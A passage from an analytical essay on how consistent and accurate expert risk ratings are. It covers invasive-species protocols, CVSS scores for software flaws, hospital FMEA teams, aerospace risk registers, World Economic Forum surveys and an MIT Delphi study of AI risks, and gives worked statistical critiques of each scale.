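| NGEIAAS (Norway) | 5 | 11 | 4.3 | Among the highest |
| GABLIS (Germany and Austria) | 3 | 12 | 3.2 | Among the highest |
| ISEIA (Belgium) | 3 | 4 | 2.8 | Among the lowest |
| EPPO-EIA (European plant protection) | 5 | 8 or 9 | 3.2 | Among the lowest |
| Harmonia+ (Belgium) | Continuous | 20 | 3.5 | Among the lowest |

Both groups include three-level and five-level protocols. In the model, ISEIA's poor result is explained by its other features, such as how little expertise it requires, and three-level scales have an advantage after adjustment for those features. But the model estimated the effects of four features from only 11 protocols. It allowed for differences between species but not for unmeasured differences between protocols, so the *p*-values make the effect of scale length look more certain than it is. The comparison of five levels with more than five is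 weaker still, because only two protocols had more than five.

In most of these protocols, the specialists answered up to 49 questions, and a rule converted their answers to the final scale. They chose the overall score themselves only in the British protocol. The study therefore shows more about how to combine many answers into one result than about how many levels an expert's rating form should have.

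González-Moreno and colleagues recommend five levels rather than three, because on a three-level scale so many species would share a score that they couldn't be ranked. They also advise choosing assessors who know the species well. The statistical support for that advice was modest. In the comparison of models, assessors' knowledge of the species had a weight of only 0.14, while the number of levels had the maximum weight of 1.

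### Scoring the answers instead of the result

A later study with some of the same researchers, *Consistency in impact assessments of invasive species is generally high* (Bernardo Madrid, González Moreno and colleagues, 2022), looked at the individual answers in 1,742 assessments of 60 species under seven protocols. It used measures of agreement between raters instead of the coefficient of variation, and rated consistency as high in 67% of assessments and low in 13%.

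The order of the protocols changed too. Harmonia+, which had been among the least consistent, was now among the most consistent, together with GISS. Only these two protocols had final scores with more than five levels. Experts can evidently give similar answers to single questions but reach different totals, or the reverse, so anyone who calls one protocol "more consistent" needs to specify which scores and which measure they mean.

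Experts can also agree well on a long scale when its levels have detailed descriptions. In *The impact is in the details*, Schulz, Mech and colleagues (2020) rated 41 insects that feed on conifers, using a nine-point scale designed to leave little room for interpretation. They all read the same sources first. They report 85% congruence, and perfect agreement on 27% of the insects. However, the study had no shorter scale for comparison, and the raters belonged to the same working group.

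The experts' ratings varied most for insects with a moderate impact. The paper suggests ambiguous information or prior impressions as reasons, but the limits of the scale probably contributed, since ratings near either end can spread in only one direction. The coefficient of variation, by contrast, exaggerates disagreement at the bottom of the scale. An analyst could therefore find the most disagreement over mild hazards or over moderate ones, depending on the measure.

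Reading the same sources probably helped as well. *How repeatable is the Environmental Impact Classification of Alien Taxa (EICAT)?* compares two independent assessments of non-native amphibians. The assessors searched the literature separately, and only a third of the combined references appeared in both assessments. This accounted for most of the differences between the assessments, although they agreed on the maximum impact of most species. Two experts on payment systems may likewise disagree because one has read a report that the other hasn't, and changing the scale would not fix that.

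### Software flaws rated twice

Experts may disagree because they know different things, but if one expert rates the same case twice without new information and gets different results, the difference is noise. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, measured both kinds of difference among people who rate security flaws in software. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. A score of 0 means "none", 0.1 to 3.9 "low", 4.0 to 6.9 "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and 9.0 to 10 "critical". The evaluator answers eight questions, each with two to four options, and a formula calculates the score from the answers.

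The main survey had 196 participants with an average of 6.5 years' experience of the system, and each rated four flaws. As part of the rating, they judged whether the damage could spread beyond the component that contains the flaw. About 60% said no and 40% said yes for every flaw on which the researchers examined this question. With that split, two randomly chosen evaluators agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% if each answered by flipping a coin.

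Such a disagreement can change the severity label. In a common type of flaw, an attacker plants malicious code in a web page, and the code runs when someone visits. Of the evaluators, 58% said that visiting the page counts as an action by the victim. Under the system's formula, a typical flaw of this type scores 6.1 (medium) if the visit counts and 7.2 (high) if it doesn't.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their four flaws again:

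| Flaw | People | Same severity label | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code stored in a web page | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection for browser cookies | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| All | 118 | 67 | 24 | 27 |

Choosing among five labels, the professionals changed their choice in 51 of the 118 pairs of ratings (43%), and 68% of them changed at least one. Ratings rose about as often as they fell, which suggests random inconsistency rather than a general shift in opinion. Scores to one decimal place may therefore look more precise than they are.

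The usual rate of change is probably lower, because the researchers chose questions that experienced users had called difficult and, for the repeat survey, picked flaws that had produced more disagreement the first time. Some participants thought two of the four flaws were unsuitable for the system, but the rate of change was about the same for those two (44%) as for the other two (42%).

One participant chose an answer only to force a low score, because the honest answers gave a result that seemed too high. Breaking a judgment into small questions therefore doesn't always prevent people from deciding the total first and choosing answers to fit it. An expert who has already decided that a loss is "moderate" can do the same.

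### Two hospital teams

Organisations often have a team agree on a score, which hides differences between its members. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, tested whether two such teams would reach the same result. Both teams came from the same London hospital trust, and each had seven members, including doctors, pharmacists and nurses. Each team listed what could go wrong when staff give adults the antibiotics vancomycin or gentamicin. It then rated the severity, probability and detectability of each failure on ten-point scales with written descriptions and multiplied the three ratings.

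Each team listed 50 failures, of which only 17 appeared on both lists. None of the 17 had the same product in both teams:

| Failure | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug given at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Wrong dose prescribed | 80 | 160 |
| Nurse not told of a new prescription | 14 | 210 |
| Prescription not written | 96 | 80 |
| Total for all shared failures | 1,165 | 4,518 |

The severity codes alone also differed significantly between the teams (*p* = 0.028). Multiplying the three scores enlarged the differences. If one team marks 5 on all three scales and the other marks 8, the products are 125 and 512, a ratio of about four to one, which is close to the ratio of the two totals.

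The teams' rankings of the 17 shared failures have a correlation of only about 0.4, and no failure was in the top five of both teams. The disagreement therefore affects priorities as well as totals. If one team had simply marked every failure higher, the order would have been the same. The teams also differed in membership (the second had four pharmacists and the first had two, for example), and with only two teams it is impossible to say how much of the disagreement came from this and how much from the scales.

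How a team arrives at its scores can also change them. In *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Ashley and Armitage (2010) had one hospital team use the same form to score 30 possible failures in giving chemotherapy, once by averaging the members' separate scores and once by discussion. Almost three fifths of the failures got different scores, and for more than a third the difference was substantial. Discussion put almost twice as many failures above the threshold for action. The study gives no evidence about which method was more accurate.

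### Agreement and accuracy

All these studies measure how close ratings are to one another, which is different from how close they are to the truth. Suppose the true loss from a payment failure is at level 5. A panel that marks 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 agrees perfectly, and every member is wrong by two levels. A panel that marks 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 disagrees, but its members are wrong by only 0.6 of a level on average. If the analyst squares the errors, the average error separates into two parts:

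average squared error = (panel mean − true level)² + variance of the marks

This is 4 + 0 = 4 for the first panel and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 for the second. Studies of consistency measure only the variance.

Professionals can also agree on a wrong answer. Wunder and colleagues asked participants what the "availability" question in CVSS covers. Most (57%) chose the same wrong answer, and 38% chose the correct one, which is given in the official documentation. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how correctly participants rated the flaws, but those who used the documentation while rating did better. About 30% had never read it. This suggests putting a loss scale's definitions on the form itself, so that experts see them while rating.

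Both hospital teams also made the same error. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compares their lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of the 22 relevant incidents, seven involved doses that staff failed to give, and neither team had listed this failure. For failures that appeared in both sources, the teams mostly gave severity scores between 5 and 7, while the incident reports recorded "no harm" or "minor harm".

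The teams did not necessarily exaggerate. They may have rated the worst plausible outcome, while the reports describe what happened, and 22 incidents are too few to show whether people occasionally die. The mismatch is another reason to tell experts which outcome to rate, as the UK government does with its reasonable worst case, because otherwise even a record of past losses can't show whether a rating was right.

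Agreement among experts is a particularly poor sign of knowledge when their scores are in the middle of the scale. González-Moreno and colleagues suggest that assessors may give intermediate scores when they have too little information. They didn't test this, but it would make sense for an expert who considers every level of a 1-to-5 scale equally likely, because the average of those levels is 3. If five such experts all mark 3, the standard deviation is zero, and the panel looks more consistent than one whose members have evidence but interpret it differently.

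## Ratings taken from a working risk register

In most of the studies described so far, the experts knew that researchers would examine their ratings. Organisations also keep risk registers, which are running lists of things that could go wrong, and staff rate the entries as part of their ordinary work. Siefert and Smith (2010), in *Cognitive Biases in the Risk Matrix*, analysed 1,412 entries from two programmes at one aerospace company. Engineers had given each risk a likelihood and a severity from 1 to 5:

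| Level | Likelihood | Share | Severity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 4% | 20 | 1% |
| 2 | 272 | 19% | 145 | 10% |
| 3 | 754 | 53% | 538 | 38% |
| 4 | 288 | 20% | 599 | 42% |
| 5 | 40 | 3% | 110 | 8% |

More than half of the likelihood ratings are at the midpoint, with 330 below it and 328 above. The most common severity rating is 4, 81% are 3 or 4, and more than four times as many are above the midpoint as below it. A general habit of choosing the middle would have affected both scales in the same way, so it can't fully explain why so many likelihood ratings are at the midpoint.

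The journal article on this research, *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases* (Smith, 2009), treats both patterns as biases in the engineers' judgment. But the patterns could also appear if every rating were correct, because a register contains only the risks someone decided to enter.

### Which risks get into a register

Few engineers would record a problem that would cost almost nothing or almost certainly never happen. Catastrophic risks should also be rare in a product whose designers have worked to remove them. Some organisations treat a near-certain problem as an "issue" and manage it separately from the risks. These practices would remove entries from both ends of the likelihood scale but mainly from the lower end of the severity scale, which matches the pattern in the table.

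An earlier thesis on the same kind of register, *Cognitive biases in risk management* (Siefert, 2007), gives some evidence of selection. It lists the likelihood and severity of 644 numbered risks. Ten of the first 31 have a severity of 1, compared with 13 of the other 613. If the numbers follow the order of entry, staff may have stopped registering trivial risks soon after the programme began, or they may have kept registering them but started to rate them higher.

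Some organisations have an explicit rule for which risks enter a register. University Hospitals Sussex's *Risk Management Policy* (2022) limits its corporate register to risks that score at least 12 or have a severity of 5. If the score is likelihood times severity, each rated from 1 to 5 as is usual, 287 of Siefert's 644 risks would qualify. None of them has a severity of 1 or 2, because even a near-certain risk with a severity of 2 scores only 10. The average severity would therefore rise from 3.2 for all the risks to 3.9 for those on the register, without anyone changing a rating.

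### Distorted judgments of probability

Siefert and Smith explain the likelihood ratings by prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little:

π(*p*) = *p*^*δ* / [*p*^*δ* + (1 − *p*)^*δ*]^(1/*δ*)

Here *p* is the true probability, π(*p*) is the weight it gets, and *δ* is about 0.69 for losses. A probability of 10% counts as 17%, and a probability of 90% counts as 77%. If engineers judged likelihood in this way, their ratings would move towards the middle of the scale.

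The distortion is too weak to produce the pattern by itself. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and each level covers 20 percentage points:

| Likelihood | True share | Share after the distortion | Share in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 13% | 4% |
| 2 | 20% | 28% | 19% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 53% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 8% | 3% |

The middle level's share rises to 30%, far below the 53% in the register. The formula also predicts more ratings below the midpoint than above it, because it lowers large probabilities more than it raises small ones. Siefert and Smith see this asymmetry in the data, and the register does have fewer 5s than 1s (40 against 58). But it has more 4s than 2s, and the totals above and below the midpoint are almost equal. An uneven spread of true likelihoods could have hidden the asymmetry, but it could also have produced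 much of the centring.

The theory also describes how much weight people give to probabilities when they choose, which is different from estimating them. Siefert and Smith also cite the television-hours experiments as evidence of a pull towards the middle. In Siefert's account, both groups mostly chose the middle option, although it stood for a different number of hours in each group.

Ignorance could explain part of the centring, since 3 is the safest mark for an engineer who has no idea how likely a problem is. She may know more about the damage it would do, such as what a replacement part costs. This would explain why the severity ratings are less centred, but not why they lean upwards.

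### A wish to convey danger

Siefert and Smith attribute the high severity ratings to features that make a risk feel worse, such as newness, dread and lack of control. They also suggest that engineers identify with the company and feel that a threat to it is a threat to them.

The average severity is 3.45, which is 0.45 above the midpoint of the five-level scale. Each level represents a tenfold increase in loss, so this fairly small shift is equivalent to multiplying the loss by about 2.8. Dread could plausibly inflate an estimate that much. However, this calculation assumes that the true average is 3, and the average risk doesn't have to be moderate just because the scale has five levels.

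The statistical test has the same problem. Siefert and Smith compare the severity ratings with a bell curve and report a chi-squared statistic of 600, where anything above about 10 counts as a mismatch. A bell curve with the same mean and spread as the ratings gives only about 26. Siefert and Smith apparently used a curve centred on 3, so their result mainly shows that the ratings don't average 3.

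Siefert's thesis also describes pressure in the opposite direction. He writes that many engineers and managers at his own company disclose as little as they can about risks and present them in the best light. He lists nine reasons for hiding risks, drawn from a survey of graduate students in systems engineering, and classes four of the reasons as fear of ridicule. Playing down risks could lower the ratings, but hiding them could raise the average rating if people register only the risks too serious to hide.

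### Leaving room for improvement

A third proposal, which Siefert and Smith call "diagonal bias", is that engineers first rate a risk high on both scales so that they can later show progress by lowering the ratings. As evidence, they report that likelihood and severity ratings rise together. The correlation is weak, at 0.22, so each rating accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

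People may also have simply put the same number in both boxes. In Siefert's list, 43% of the risks have the same code for likelihood and severity, compared with the 30% expected if the two ratings were unrelated.

The motive is plausible. The Winton Centre's *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* reports that members of the public were biased towards moving risks from one colour of cell to another, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. An engineer who expects her managers to share it might first place a risk just inside the red cells, where one step down would change its colour.

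Ratings should fall over time if engineers do leave room for improvement, but they should also fall if the engineers fix the problems. A better test would look for ratings that fell even though nobody had worked on the risk.

### Why the ratings can't settle the question

Different situations can produce identical registers. In the first account of the invented example below, engineers rate risks honestly but enter few of the minor ones and all of the catastrophic ones. In the second, they enter every risk but raise one in six of those at levels 1 to 4 by one level.

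| Severity | Entries in the register | Honest engineers: risks that exist | Honest engineers: share registered | Exaggerating engineers: risks that exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2,000 | 1% | 24 |
| 2 | 145 | 1,450 | 10% | 169 |
| 3 | 538 | 1,076 | 50% | 612 |
| 4 | 599 | 666 | 90% | 596 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 100% | 11 |

Both accounts fit the recorded severities, but one implies 110 potential catastrophes and the other 11. More entries of the same kind would not help decide between them, because both accounts predict the same distribution for a register of any length.

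To tell them apart, an analyst would need to know what the risks cost when they materialised. If most of the problems rated level 5 cost a level 4 amount, the engineers had exaggerated. Even this comparison could mislead, because staff work hardest to limit the damage from the risks they rate highest. Siefert and Smith did not know the subject of any of the risks, so they also couldn't ask another engineer whether a rating seemed reasonable.

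In one case Siefert describes, a supplier reported that a new piece of avionics would probably miss an important specification, and the company entered this in its risk register as almost certain and serious. The unit did miss the specification. But the company had deliberately set stricter limits than the customer needed, so it relaxed them and the project succeeded.

Siefert counts this as an overestimate of both likelihood and severity. The severity rating does seem too high, but the likelihood rating was right if the risk was "the unit misses its specification" and wrong if it was "the unit fails the customer".

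### Entries that are not separate judgments

Siefert's list also contains long runs of identical ratings. Fifteen consecutive entries, numbered between 508 and 537, have a 2 on both scales, and the last twelve entries in the list have a 3 on both. About 21% of all entries have two 3s, so if the entries were independent, the chance that twelve given entries would all have two 3s is about one in 100 million.

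An engineer may have rated a group of similar parts together, copied an earlier entry, or entered two 3s as placeholders until someone could assess the risks properly. Such placeholders, like a slider's starting position, can add midpoint answers that nobody meant. The runs of identical ratings also weaken the statistical tests, which treat each entry as a separate judgment.

### What the piling-up costs

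In the register of 1,412 risks, two risks drawn at random have the same severity rating 34% of the time, calculated by squaring each level's share of the risks and adding the results. If the engineers had used all five levels equally, the figure would be 20%. A scale with only three levels, used equally, would produce about as many ties as the register has. Two risks have the same likelihood rating 37% of the time. In Siefert's list, 11% of pairs share both ratings, compared with 4% if all 25 combinations of severity and likelihood were equally common.

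Suppose a manager can treat only the 200 most severe of the 1,412 risks. She takes all 110 at level 5, then has to choose 90 of the 599 at level 4, and the severity ratings don't distinguish between them.

A one-point change in the middle of the scale also has a large effect on rank. Moving a risk from 3 to 4 lifts it past about 570 others (counting half of those it ties with), or 40% of the list, compared with about 80 for a move from 1 to 2. The specialists who rated software flaws twice often changed the severity label without new evidence. If engineers are similarly inconsistent, much of the order in the middle of the register is due to chance.

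Splitting each of levels 3 and 4 in two would reduce the ties in severity from 34% to 18% if engineers used both halves of each level equally. This would help only if they could tell the halves apart. If most of the registered risks would cause similar losses, the ties are correct, and the manager needs another basis for choosing among them.

### Other registers

Published distributions from other registers are rare. Siefert's own list is the closest comparison. His charts, which seem to include a few more risks than the list, give these shares:

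| Level | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% |
| 3 | 49% | 41% |
| 4 | 21% | 32% |
| 5 | 4% | 6% |

Likelihood is centred here too, but the most common severity is 3 instead of 4. Severity ratings still lean upwards, with 38% above the midpoint and 21% below it, though much less than in the larger set. Both sets come from two programmes at one company and probably overlap, so this isn't independent confirmation. But the smaller set can't simply be part of the larger one, since it has 23 risks at severity 1 and the larger set has only 20. One possible reason is that some ratings changed between the two analyses.

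Douglas Hubbard, a critic of scoring methods, gives a broader figure. According to eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post about his work, 75% of all responses on a five-point scale are 3 or 4. The shares in the aerospace register are similar, at 74% for likelihood and 81% for severity. The post doesn't give separate figures for likelihood and severity or describe the organisations, so it supports the clustering at 3 and 4 but not the difference between the two scales.

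Hospital registers appear to show that difference. PwC's *Managing risk in the NHS* (2022) covers the lists of strategic risks that 50 NHS trust boards use. In each of the ten main areas of risk, the average severity (3.60 to 4.15) was higher than the average likelihood (3.10 to 3.48). Boards presumably concentrate on serious risks, so selection may account for much of this gap. The averages also can't show whether ratings cluster around the midpoint, because a 3.3 could come from mostly 3s or from a mixture of 1s and 5s.

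A year later, PwC's *Managing Risk in the NHS* (2023), which covers 43 NHS organisations, showed the reverse, with likelihood higher than severity in all ten areas. The most probable reason is that the table's two columns were swapped by mistake. If they are swapped back, the severities differ from the previous year's by only 0.10 on average, compared with 0.33 as printed, and the likelihoods are also closer to the previous year's. With that correction, severity ratings tend to be higher than likelihood ratings in both years, as in the aerospace register.

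## Large expert surveys of global risks and AI risks

The ratings in a risk register depend partly on which risks staff choose to enter. Large expert surveys avoid this problem because the organisers fix the list of risks in advance. Hundreds of people then rate those risks on the same scale. The published results still depend on the scale's levels and labels, and on how the organisers combine the answers.

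### Three ways of asking about global risks

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on a survey of people from business, government, universities and other institutions. They rated the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 risks from 1 ("low severity") to 7 ("high severity"), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The points in between had no labels. 1,105 people rated at least one risk, and the Forum took a simple average of the ratings for each.

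Respondents were supposed to consider the effects on people, the economy and the environment worldwide, but no point on the scale stood for an amount. Two economists who both expect a financial crisis to cost $2 trillion could therefore mark 4 and 7. Earlier reports used different questions:

| Report | How respondents judged severity | Middle of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Impact from 1 to 5, with a label on every level | 3, "moderate impact" |
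| 2022 | Chose nine of 37 risks and ranked them | None |
| 2026 | Severity from 1 to 7, with labels only at the ends | 4, no label |

Stretching the old scale to fit the new one, so that 1 stays at 1, 3 becomes 4 and 5 becomes 7, does not necessarily make the 2017 and 2026 averages comparable, because the top of the old scale was "catastrophic impact" and the top of the new one is only "high severity". Suppose that on the old scale 20% of a panel would call a risk moderate (3), 50% severe (4) and 30% catastrophic (5). The average is 4.1, which stretches to 5.65. On the new scale, the first group might mark 4, the second might divide equally between 6 and 7, and the third might mark 7. The average would then be 6.15, so the risk would seem half a point worse even though nobody had changed their mind.

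The treatment of likelihood also changed. For the 2017 report, the World Economic Forum asked about it separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. A respondent who thought nuclear war very unlikely but disastrous could mark 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. In 2026 she had only a severity scale, and the phrase "likely impact" doesn't make clear whether to allow for the chance that the war never happens. She might mark 7 for the damage it would do, or 2 because she doesn't expect it within two years. If half the panel marked 7 and half marked 2 for these reasons, the average would be 4.5, close to the middle of the scale, even though no one had given a middle rating.

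The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) explains that ranking replaced the 1-to-5 ratings so that respondents could answer with more confidence. A risk got 9 points each time someone ranked it first, 8 for second place, and so on down to 2 for eighth, with no points listed for ninth. With ranking, respondents don't have to guess what a 4 means. But everyone who completed the ranking gave out the same 44 points, so if all 37 risks had become twice as dangerous, the totals would have stayed the same. A risk that everyone considered the tenth worst would get nothing, while one that 5% of respondents ranked first and everyone else left out would average 0.45 points per respondent.

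None of these questions is clearly the best, but because the question has changed, the reports don't form a continuous record of severity. Comparing a risk's rank across reports is safer than comparing its scores, though the list of risks has also changed, and ratings depend partly on which other risks are listed.

### How small differences become a ranking

When many people rate different risks, the average ratings tend to be close together. Suppose 70% of respondents know about two risks and rate them 6 and 5 on average, while the other 30% know nothing about either and mark 4 for both. The published averages would be 5.4 and 4.7, so the gap would shrink from 1 point to 0.7. The 33 risks range from asset bubbles to biodiversity loss, so most respondents probably rate many that they know little about.

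A ranking then turns small gaps between averages into whole places. As an invented example, suppose the 33 averages were evenly spaced from 4.0 to 5.5, so that neighbouring risks were 0.047 points apart. If all 1,105 people rated every risk, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for each risk and a correlation of 0.5 between their ratings of any two, the standard error of the difference between two averages would be 0.045. About 15% of neighbouring pairs would then be in the wrong order by chance, and about a quarter would swap places between two surveys of people with the same opinions. A rise of one or two places could therefore be due to chance alone.

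Averages can also hide disagreement, since a risk that everyone scores 5 has the same average as one that 60% score 7 and 40% score 2. The Forum can tell these apart by the share of people who chose 6 or 7, the scores it treats as "most severe" in a later question. That share would be 0% for the first risk and 60% for the second.

The Forum already reports the share of respondents who chose each answer to another question in the same survey, about the outlook for the world. Respondents choose from five descriptions, from "calm" to "stormy". The middle one is "unsettled", defined as some instability and a moderate risk of global catastrophes. Choosing it therefore expresses a specific view of the outlook, whereas choosing 4 on the severity scale could also mean "no idea".

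### What counted as catastrophic in the AI-risk study

Saeri and colleagues defined their levels in much more detail. They ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously and see a summary of the other answers between rounds. Experts rated only risks within their own fields, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, the question was how likely each level of harm was over the next five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Experts spread 100 points over the five levels. Three of the ten columns in their rubric were:

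| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Below $10,000 | No impact to minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
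| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse |

A loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level on the scale, because the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion without extending the level below. Six experts who tried out the questionnaire before the main study had said that $10 billion was too low. Some of the harms already exceeded $10 billion a year. The researchers considered adding a sixth level but decided that it would make the task harder without adding enough precision.

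During the study, an expert on inequality and unemployment asked which category to use for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. If she put the chance of such a loss at 40%, she would assign 40 points to either "severe" or "catastrophic", depending on which way she rounded.

The "severe" level runs from about 100 deaths to a million, a range of 10,000 to one, but in money it covers a range of only 100 to one. The death and money thresholds for a catastrophe also don't match. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

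Experts were supposed to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so the kind with the lowest threshold could determine the answer. Including more kinds of harm also makes a top rating more likely. If each of the ten kinds independently had a 2% chance of reaching the top level, the chance that at least one would reach it would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. In practice the harms are related, so the increase is smaller.

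### One disaster or five years of losses

The experts' written comments show that they didn't all imagine the same kind of catastrophe. Some treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because it adds up to $100 billion over five years. According to two such comments, cyberattacks and financial scams were already past that amount. Another expert noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

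An expert who adds up losses around the world in this way has almost no use for the lower levels. Few of the 24 risks could cost the whole world less than $100 million over five years, so the expert would have to give nearly all the points to the top two levels. Yet the average for weapons and cyberattacks was 3.49 on the five-level scale, between "substantial" and "severe". Apparently many experts rated something else, such as a single event, or counted only the damage that AI added.

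Others seem to have thought about the mix of incidents. An expert on attacks against AI systems expected frequent substantial incidents, some severe ones and a low chance of catastrophe. Rating the mix can give very different numbers from rating the worst incident, even when the underlying belief is the same. Suppose an expert expects 100 independent incidents over five years, each with a 1% chance of being catastrophic. She would give "catastrophic" 1 point if she divided her points according to the mix, but 63 if she rated the worst incident, because the chance of at least one catastrophic incident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

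It was also unclear how much of the harm to attribute to AI. One expert gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some patients, who then miss out on transplants. An estimate could count all the resulting deaths or only those beyond what the likely alternative would cause. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post by one of the researchers, asked how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered every source of risk. If they barely changed, he suggested, experts might be associating AI with dangers that existed anyway.

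These differences affect the study's best-known result, that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary, adds that such a chance would be intolerable under most established risk management frameworks. The paper cites two sets of US dam safety guidelines to support a similar statement. A dam failure is a sudden event that can kill many people, whereas losses of $20 billion a year, spread over the world, are about 0.02% of annual global output. Such losses could still justify strict rules, but the limits for dams aren't evidence that they do.

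### Equal averages with different chances of catastrophe

The researchers also reduced each set of probabilities to one number, the average level. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation with an example. If the five levels have probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, multiplying each level's number by its probability gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to an average of 2.55. The five risks with the highest averages were:

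| Risk | Average level | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means that AI systems could help to cause mass harm, for example through deception or weapons development. "Competitive dynamics" means that a race between companies or countries leads to the release of unsafe systems. Their averages are the same because experts gave competitive dynamics more points at the levels just below the top. Both of these invented distributions reproduce the published figures:

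| Risk | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 5% | 15% | 27.5% | 31% | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 5% | 11% | 30.6% | 36.8% | 16.6% |

If a typical catastrophe costs $1 trillion and a typical severe loss costs $1 billion, catastrophes contribute $215 billion to the expected loss from dangerous capabilities and $166 billion to the expected loss from competitive dynamics. All the other levels together add less than $1 billion to either, so the expected loss from dangerous capabilities is about 30% larger.

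The difference between 21.5% and 16.6% could still be due to chance. Judging by the confidence intervals, it is about 1.4 standard errors if the two groups of experts were independent. The evidence of a difference is stronger for false information, whose chance of catastrophe is 8.7 percentage points lower than that of dangerous capabilities, or about 2.6 standard errors. The average levels of these two risks differ by only 0.05, so someone who read only the averages would think them almost equally serious.

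A panel's average probability also doesn't show what a typical expert believes. If 15% of the experts gave "catastrophic" a probability of 80% and the rest gave it about 11%, the average would be 21.5%, nearly twice the panel median. Saeri and colleagues say that experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, so it would be useful to publish the medians beside the averages.

Asking for priorities in another way changed the order of the risks. All 272 experts could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest worries, including risks outside their specialism. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but 20th by average severity. Part of the difference may be due to who answered, since only specialists had rated severity, but the Forum's switch between ratings and rankings could have had similar effects.

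### How far an even split could explain the answers

An expert who gave every level 20 points would produce an average of 3.0 and a 20% chance of catastrophe. The estimated chances of catastrophe for dangerous capabilities and weapons are close to 20%, so experts may have leaned towards dividing their points equally, as partition dependence would predict.

They can't all have done so completely, because the highest averages were well above 3.0. The experts also distinguished between scenarios. When they assumed that governments and organisations would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the average level fell by 0.36 to 0.53 for all 24 risks. Some experts also used extreme numbers. One gave the two lowest levels 0.1% each for disinformation, because it had already led to deaths in the war in Ukraine.

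A partial pull towards equal shares is harder to exclude. Working backwards from the reported chances with Clemen and Ulu's model, where *w* is the weight on the equal split (here 20%), gives:

| Reported chance | Belief if *w* is 0 | Belief if *w* is 0.25 | Belief if *w* is 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5% | 21.5% | 22.0% | 22.2% |
| 12.8% | 12.8% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 0% | impossible |

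The bias would hardly affect the risks near 20%, because the equal share is close to what the experts reported. It would matter much more at the 10% line. With a weight of 0.25, the same as for members of the Decision Analysis Society, a risk would need a reported chance of at least 12.5% to reflect a belief of at least 10%. The number of risks above the line could then be well below 18.

The finding that all 24 risks still had a more than 5% chance with mitigations is even weaker. At that weight, the equal split alone adds 5 points, so a panel could report 5% for something it considered impossible.

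The data limit how large the bias could have been. For competitive dynamics, the estimated chance of catastrophe with mitigations was only about 7%. A weight of 0.35 on equal shares would produce that much by itself, so the average weight for that panel can't have been higher. It may have been lower, though panels with less evidence may have relied more on equal shares.

The weight is unknown because every expert saw the same five levels. The researchers could have measured it by showing half of the experts a scale with the top level split in two, for example at $1 trillion and 10 million deaths. They have published their data, so other analysts could at least count how many experts gave 20% to each of the five levels. A nearly flat average doesn't show that many experts did this, because the average would also be 20% for each level if a different fifth of the panel were certain of each one.

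Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts were not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that earlier research found specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. They also warn that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. They describe the probabilities as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and the 10% line as a convenient reference level.

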